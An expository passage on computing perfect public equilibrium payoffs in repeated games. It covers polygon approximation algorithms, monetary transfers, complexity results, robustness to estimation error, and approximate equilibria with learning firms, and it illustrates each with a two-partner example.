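One can check whether a finite automaton is a PPE by solving some linear equations and comparing a few numbers. Finding every PPE payoff at a given discount factor is much harder, partly because the set of payoffs generally has no simple shape. The partnership's symmetric payoffs form an interval, which is described by its two endpoints. If the partners may behave differently, the payoffs fill a region of the plane, and a program has to store the region's whole boundary.

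Each application of the operator $B$ can make that boundary more complicated. Abreu and Sannikov (2014), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring*, note that even when players observe each other's actions, $n$ rounds might produce $|A|^{n+1}$ corners, where $|A|$ is the number of action profiles. With the partnership's four profiles, ten rounds could produce about four million corners. The computation also takes more rounds when players are more patient. For the partnership, it took 53 rounds at $\delta = 0.9$ and 550 at $\delta = 0.99$.

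Mixed actions add another difficulty. For a pure profile, the signal probabilities are known numbers, so the incentive constraints are linear in the promised payoffs and a linear program can handle them. Now suppose partner 2 works with probability $m$. Partner 1's effort then raises the chance of a good signal by $0.3 + 0.1m$, and if $g$ is the gap between her promises after good and bad signals, she is willing to work when

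$$\delta\,(0.3 + 0.1m)\,g \ge 1-\delta.$$

Both $m$ and $g$ are variables in the program, and here they are multiplied together, so the problem is not linear. Fixing $m$ makes it linear again, but there are infinitely many values of $m$ to try. The programs described below therefore compute pure-strategy payoffs.

### Polygons from outside and inside

Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin (2003), in *Computing Supergame Equilibria*, avoid the growing number of corners by measuring the set in fixed directions. Their method is for games with observed actions.

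1. Choose a number of directions, such as 72 spaced evenly around a circle, and start with a polygon that contains all feasible payoffs.
2. For each direction and each action profile, solve a linear program to find the farthest payoff in that direction that the profile can support with promises from the current polygon.
3. In each direction, keep the farthest payoff over all profiles and draw a side of the new polygon through it, at right angles to the direction.
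4. Repeat until the polygon hardly moves.

Every equilibrium payoff lies inside this outer polygon, but some payoffs inside it may not be equilibrium payoffs. To find payoffs that certainly are, Judd and colleagues shrink the final polygon by 2 or 3 per cent and test whether the smaller set generates itself. If it does, every payoff in it is an equilibrium payoff. *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games* provides outer and inner bounds of the same kind for games in which a state changes over time.

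In the partnership, the two polygons bound the best symmetric payoff from above and below. At $\delta = 0.9$, 53 rounds of the outer approximation give an upper bound of 1.751. Shrinking the resulting interval by 2 per cent gives $[0, 1.716]$, which is self-generating, so the true maximum lies between 1.716 and 1.751.

At $\delta = 0.587$, just below grim trigger's threshold, the outer calculation alone can give a wrong answer. The upper end falls to 1.756 after seven rounds, and the last step is only 0.004. A program that stops when a step is smaller than 0.005 would report 1.756 as the answer. But effort requires a gap of 1.759, which no longer fits in the interval, so the upper end then falls towards zero, as it did at 0.57.

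The inner test can also fail when the outer answer is right. At $\delta = 0.59$ the partners can get 1.75, but effort requires a gap of 1.737. Shrinking the interval by 2 per cent leaves it 1.715 long, which is too short to support effort. Abreu and Sannikov found a similar failure in a game with three actions per player, whose equilibrium payoffs at $\delta = 0.6$ form a thin triangle. They suggest applying the operator repeatedly to the shrunken set and checking whether the resulting sets together cover that set. If they do, every payoff in it is an equilibrium payoff. This works for their triangle but not for the partnership at 0.59, where the shrunken interval collapses.

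The number of directions also limits accuracy. For a disc of radius 3, using 72 directions leaves an error of about 0.003, however many iterations the program runs. Coleman and Sargent provide a notebook that applies the outer method to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Easier cases: observed actions and money

Abreu and Sannikov show that when two players observe each other's actions, the payoff set has at most $3|A|$ corners, where $|A|$ is the number of action profiles. A game with two actions per player therefore has at most 12. Each corner either comes from repeating one action profile for ever or requires at least one player to be indifferent about deviating.

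To see why, suppose a corner $v$ comes from playing $a$ today with a different continuation payoff $w$, and both players strictly prefer to comply. Then $v$ lies on the line between today's payoff and $w$. Because compliance is strictly preferred, the continuation payoff can move slightly from $w$ towards $v$ without breaking either incentive constraint. This generates an equilibrium payoff just beyond $v$, on the other side from $w$. So $v$ lies between two equilibrium payoffs and can't be a corner.

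Their algorithm therefore keeps at most four points per action profile in each round. For a duopoly with 15 output levels per firm, it took 0.34 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 51 seconds for a program by Judd and colleagues that used 72 directions. This comparison is rough because the programs were written in different languages. Once the algorithm has identified which constraint binds at each corner, it can often solve for the corners exactly.

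The argument relies on the geometry of two-player games. Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov (2020), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring*, give an example with more than two players in which the payoff set has infinitely many corners.

Letting players pay each other simplifies the problem in a different way, even when signals are noisy. *Infinitely repeated games with public monitoring and monetary transfers* (Goldlücke and Kranz, 2012) gives an algorithm that computes the pure-strategy PPE payoffs exactly at every discount factor. The players can divide their total payoff through payments at the start, so the set of payoffs depends on only $n+1$ numbers for $n$ players, namely the highest total payoff and each player's lowest payoff.

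In the partnership, the highest total payoff is 3.5 and each partner's lowest payoff is 0. With voluntary payments, the payoff set is therefore the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(3.5,0)$ and $(0,3.5)$ when $\delta$ is at least 0.588, and only $(0,0)$ when $\delta$ is lower. The payments don't raise the total above 3.5, because a bad signal must still make both partners worse off. They can do this by giving money to an outsider or by letting a public random draw decide whether they stop cooperating.

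Payments can also reduce the patience that cooperation requires. In *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers* (Goldlücke and Kranz, 2015), two players who observe each other's actions get 4 and 2 if both cooperate, and 0 and 1 if both defect. Player 1 would get 5 by defecting alone, and player 2 would get 6. Without payments, grim trigger keeps player 1 cooperating if $\delta \geq 0.2$, but player 2 only if $\delta \geq 0.8$. If player 1 pays 3 to player 2 at the start of every period after the first, both are willing to cooperate at $\delta = 0.5$.

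Goldlücke and Kranz note that payoffs with transfers are also an upper bound on payoffs without them. For the partnership, this bound is loose, since even very patient partners can't get more than 2.38 each without transfers.

### Two players, noisy signals and no money

Karabegovic's algorithm handles this case directly and stores the payoff set as a polygon. In the example with signal probabilities of 2/3, 1/2 and 1/4, an exact calculation at $\delta = 0.9$ took about 64 hours to reach round 17. With an option that removes corners lying close to a straight line between others, the program finished after 44 rounds in about ten minutes. But removing corners from a convex polygon makes it smaller, so it may cut off equilibrium payoffs. The result is a useful approximation, but it is not a guaranteed upper bound, and without an inner calculation it isn't a lower bound either.

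The linear programs for patient players offer a quick check on a computed polygon, since their bounds hold at every discount factor. With these signals, the score with equal weights is 0 if both partners work and 2 if only one does, so no pure PPE can give them more than 2 in total. If the polygon includes payoffs that total more than 2, the iteration was stopped too early.

Karabegovic also studies a duopoly with three output levels per firm and the same payoffs as one of Abreu and Sannikov's examples. Each firm's output affects a separate signal. At $\delta = 0.9$ the algorithm finds almost all the feasible payoffs above the minmax, but at 0.5 and below it finds only the one-shot equilibrium. In Abreu and Sannikov's version, where the firms observe outputs directly, there are other equilibria even at $\delta = 0.3$.

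The current program handles up to three actions per player and runs efficiently with up to four signals. Karabegovic leaves an inner approximation and games with more players to future work.

### What the complexity results cover

Several results in computer science sound as if they settled how hard these computations are, but they concern different problems.

- **One Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game.** This problem is PPAD-complete even with two players. A fast general method for it would also solve every other problem in a large class in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Since repeating a one-shot equilibrium is a PPE, finding some PPE is no harder than this.
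- **One Nash equilibrium of a repeated game.** *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) cites results suggesting that this remains hard with more than two players. It shows that one can find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time if the players have limited computing power and public-key encryption exists. The threats behind that equilibrium may be empty, so it need not be perfect.
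- **An exact equilibrium when players take turns.** Velner (2012), in *The Complexity of Infinitely Repeated Alternating Move Games*, shows that this is as hard as finding a winning strategy in a mean-payoff game, in which two players move along the edges of a graph and care about long-run averages.
- **All payoffs with two players and observed actions.** Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov derive bounds on the complexity of this problem for pure strategies with public randomisation.

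None of these results shows how hard it is to compute the full set of PPE payoffs when signals are noisy and the discount factor is fixed.

### When the probabilities are estimates

So far, $p$, $q$ and $r$ have been known exactly. In practice they are estimates, and some strategy profiles remain equilibria despite much larger errors than others.

At $\delta = 0.9$, grim trigger remains an equilibrium for any $q$ up to 0.794. The tolerant trigger that gives the partners 1.75 fails if $q$ is 0.51 instead of 0.5. Shirking once then yields 1.7525, slightly more than working. The best equilibrium is fragile because it leaves the partners exactly indifferent. Forgiving a little less makes it more robust:

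| Probability of forgiving a bad signal | Payoff to each partner | Highest $q$ at which it is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.841 | 1.750 | 0.500 |
| 0.82 | 1.721 | 0.541 |
| 0.8 | 1.695 | 0.572 |
| 0.7 | 1.575 | 0.665 |
| 0 (grim trigger) | 1.053 | 0.794 |

Lowering the probability from 0.841 to 0.8 reduces each partner's payoff by 3 per cent and allows an error of 0.07 in $q$. Estimating $q$ with a 95 per cent margin of error of 0.07 takes about 200 observations, while a margin of 0.01 takes about 9,600.

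Estimating $q$ requires observations from periods in which exactly one partner shirked. If the partners follow the equilibrium, this never happens while they cooperate. They can learn $p$ from experience, but to estimate $q$ they need experiments, earlier relationships or engineering knowledge. A long record of successful cooperation therefore provides little evidence about whether the incentives to cooperate are as strong as the partners believe.

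A practical test is to calculate how far the probabilities can move before any incentive constraint fails, and compare this margin with the likely estimation error. If the margin is too small, it is better to accept a lower payoff. All the estimates can be wrong at once, so the test should use the least favourable combination of errors. Grim trigger at $\delta = 0.9$ remains an equilibrium with errors of up to 0.117 in both $p$ and $q$, and it doesn't depend on $r$. The profile that follows the last signal, at $\delta = 0.7$, tolerates errors of only about 0.012 in $p$, $q$ and $r$.

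### Equilibria for every possible signal structure

Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, propose a stricter requirement for players who don't know the signal probabilities. They call a public profile a perfect public ex post equilibrium if it is a PPE in every possible case. The players don't need to agree on how likely each case is, because no player would want to deviate even after learning which one is true.

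Suppose the partners know that $q$ is either 0.5 or 0.6, and the expected payoffs are the same in both cases. At $\delta = 0.9$, they can forgive bad signals with probability 0.778. This leaves them indifferent if $q$ is 0.6 and makes working strictly better if it is 0.5. Each gets 1.667 in both cases. If $q$ is 0.5, that is 0.083 less than each could get if they knew its value.

Play can also adapt as signals reveal which case is true. If the first signal reveals the true case, the players can continue with player 1's favourite PPE in one case and player 2's in the other. The recursive method still works, but each promise must now include a payoff for every player in every case.

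An equilibrium of this kind may not exist. In the partnership, permanent shirking qualifies because shirking is always better in a single period. In other games, the best one-shot action may depend on the unknown case, and then there may be no profile that satisfies the requirement at a given discount factor.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto prove a folk theorem for patient players under conditions like those of the earlier folk theorem, plus the requirement that the signals can reveal the true case even when one player deviates. In one of their partnership examples with uncertain productivity, equilibrium payoffs can stay well below efficiency, although patient partners could approach efficiency in either case if they knew which one was true.

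Unlike the belief-free equilibria discussed earlier, these equilibria don't require players to be indifferent, so small private differences in taste need not undermine them.

### Testing before punishing

In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), players use statistical tests to decide when to punish. They agree to randomise with certain probabilities and see one another's choices, but not the probabilities behind them. If a test gives strong enough evidence that someone is using different probabilities, everyone switches permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

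The test needs two properties. The chance of ever punishing honest players must be at most some small number $\gamma$, and it must detect any substantial deviation within a finite average time $\tau$. If a player's target payoff is $v$, the highest possible payoff is $\bar u$ and the punishment payoff is $\underline u$, patience is sufficient when

$$\delta^{\tau} \ge \frac{\bar u - (1-\gamma)v}{\bar u - \underline u}.$$

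Suppose these payoffs are 0.8, 1 and 0.2, and the chance of false punishment is 5 per cent. The right-hand side is then 0.3, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.976 if detection takes 50 periods on average, and at least 0.998 if it takes 500.

Capitaine and colleagues offer two versions. The first tests for deviations continuously and limits the chance of false punishment over the whole game. It yields an approximate Nash equilibrium, but only against players who deviate in the same way every period. The second tests separate blocks of periods. It deters deviations of any form and gives approximate subgame perfection after all but a small fraction of histories, but it doesn't limit the chance of false punishment over the whole game.

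The partnership shows why limiting false punishments over the whole game conflicts with exact equilibrium. If honest partners have only a 5 per cent chance of ever being punished, then as long as no punishment has started, the remaining chance must eventually approach zero. Shirking once makes a bad signal at most five times as likely, so it raises that chance at most fivefold. After a long enough time without punishment, a partner would therefore gain by shirking. An exact equilibrium has to keep punishment likely enough to deter shirking, so honest partners must continue to risk it.

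### Approximate equilibria and bounded memory

An approximate PPE, or ε-PPE, allows small gains from deviating. After every public history, no player may be able to gain more than $\varepsilon$.

We can still test a profile with one-shot deviations, but small gains can add up. If no one-shot deviation raises a player's average payoff by more than $\eta$, then no deviation, however long, raises it by more than $\eta + \delta\eta + \delta^2\eta + \dots = \eta/(1-\delta)$. In the tolerant trigger with $q = 0.51$, shirking once gains 0.0025, so the total gain can't exceed 0.025. The best deviation is to shirk in every period, which gains 0.0147. The profile is therefore an ε-PPE with $\varepsilon = 0.015$, which is less than 1 per cent of the partners' payoff.

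Tolerating even a tiny gain from deviating can greatly enlarge the set of payoffs. At $\delta = 0.587$, no strongly symmetric equilibrium gives the partners more than 0. But if they followed grim trigger, they would get 1.751 each, and neither could gain more than 0.003 by deviating. Whether they can cooperate at this discount factor depends on whether they would deviate for such a small gain.

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) uses ε-PPE to study firms that learn how to compete. The firms base their outputs only on the last $L$ public signals, which can serve as the state of a finite Markov game, where the next state depends only on the current state and actions. Wang and Wu show that a profile is an ε-PPE exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of this finite game from every state. With two possible signals, the game has $2^{L+1}-1$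 states, including those at the start when fewer than $L$ signals exist. There are 3 states for $L = 1$ and 2,047 for $L = 10$.

If the other firms respond only to the last $L$ signals, older signals don't help a firm predict what they will do, so it is enough to check deviations that also depend only on those $L$ signals. Grim trigger doesn't fit this framework, because a single bad signal affects play forever.

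In Wang and Wu's model, each firm forms a belief about how its rivals will act after each recent history. It keeps this belief for a long stretch of play, usually choosing outputs that are nearly optimal given the belief, and then tests it against the data. If the belief fails, the firm draws a new one at random. Even if the belief passes, the firm occasionally tries another, but less often when it expects higher profits.

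As testing errors and experiments become rarer, the firms spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria. Among these, the process favours those that give the worst-off firm the highest expected profit, because that firm is the most likely to experiment and disturb the outcome. A longer memory never lowers this expected profit.

If firms are patient, their signals are accurate and they remember enough of them, some choice of learning parameters ensures that every long-run outcome gives each firm more than the lowest Cournot profit. With identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to those from the best symmetric outputs, even though the firms never explicitly try to maximise joint profit. Playing the Cournot outputs for ever is still a PPE, but the learning process moves away from it.

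The punishment strategy checked in the proof can be applied to the earlier duopoly with $p(Q) = 12 - Q$. The firms choose outputs in steps of 0.5 and see a noisy report of each firm's output. They produce 3 each, for a profit of 18 each, unless either of the last two reports was suspicious, in which case they produce the Cournot output of 4 each, for a profit of 16 each. A report is suspicious if it is close to neither (3, 3) nor (4, 4), so punishing as prescribed doesn't trigger more punishment unless a report is badly wrong.

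A firm can gain at most 2.25 by deviating once, while two periods of punishment reduce its payoff by 4 before discounting. At $\delta = 0.9$, Wang and Wu's inequality implies that these strategies form an equilibrium if at most 9 per cent of reports contain a large error. If 5 per cent of reports trigger punishment by mistake, each firm still earns 17.83 on average.

The learning process requires firms to know the game's payoffs and signal probabilities, update their beliefs on a common schedule, and restart the game repeatedly to collect data on its opening periods. The number of states also grows rapidly with memory. Wang and Wu leave to future work a version that firms could run independently and on a larger scale.
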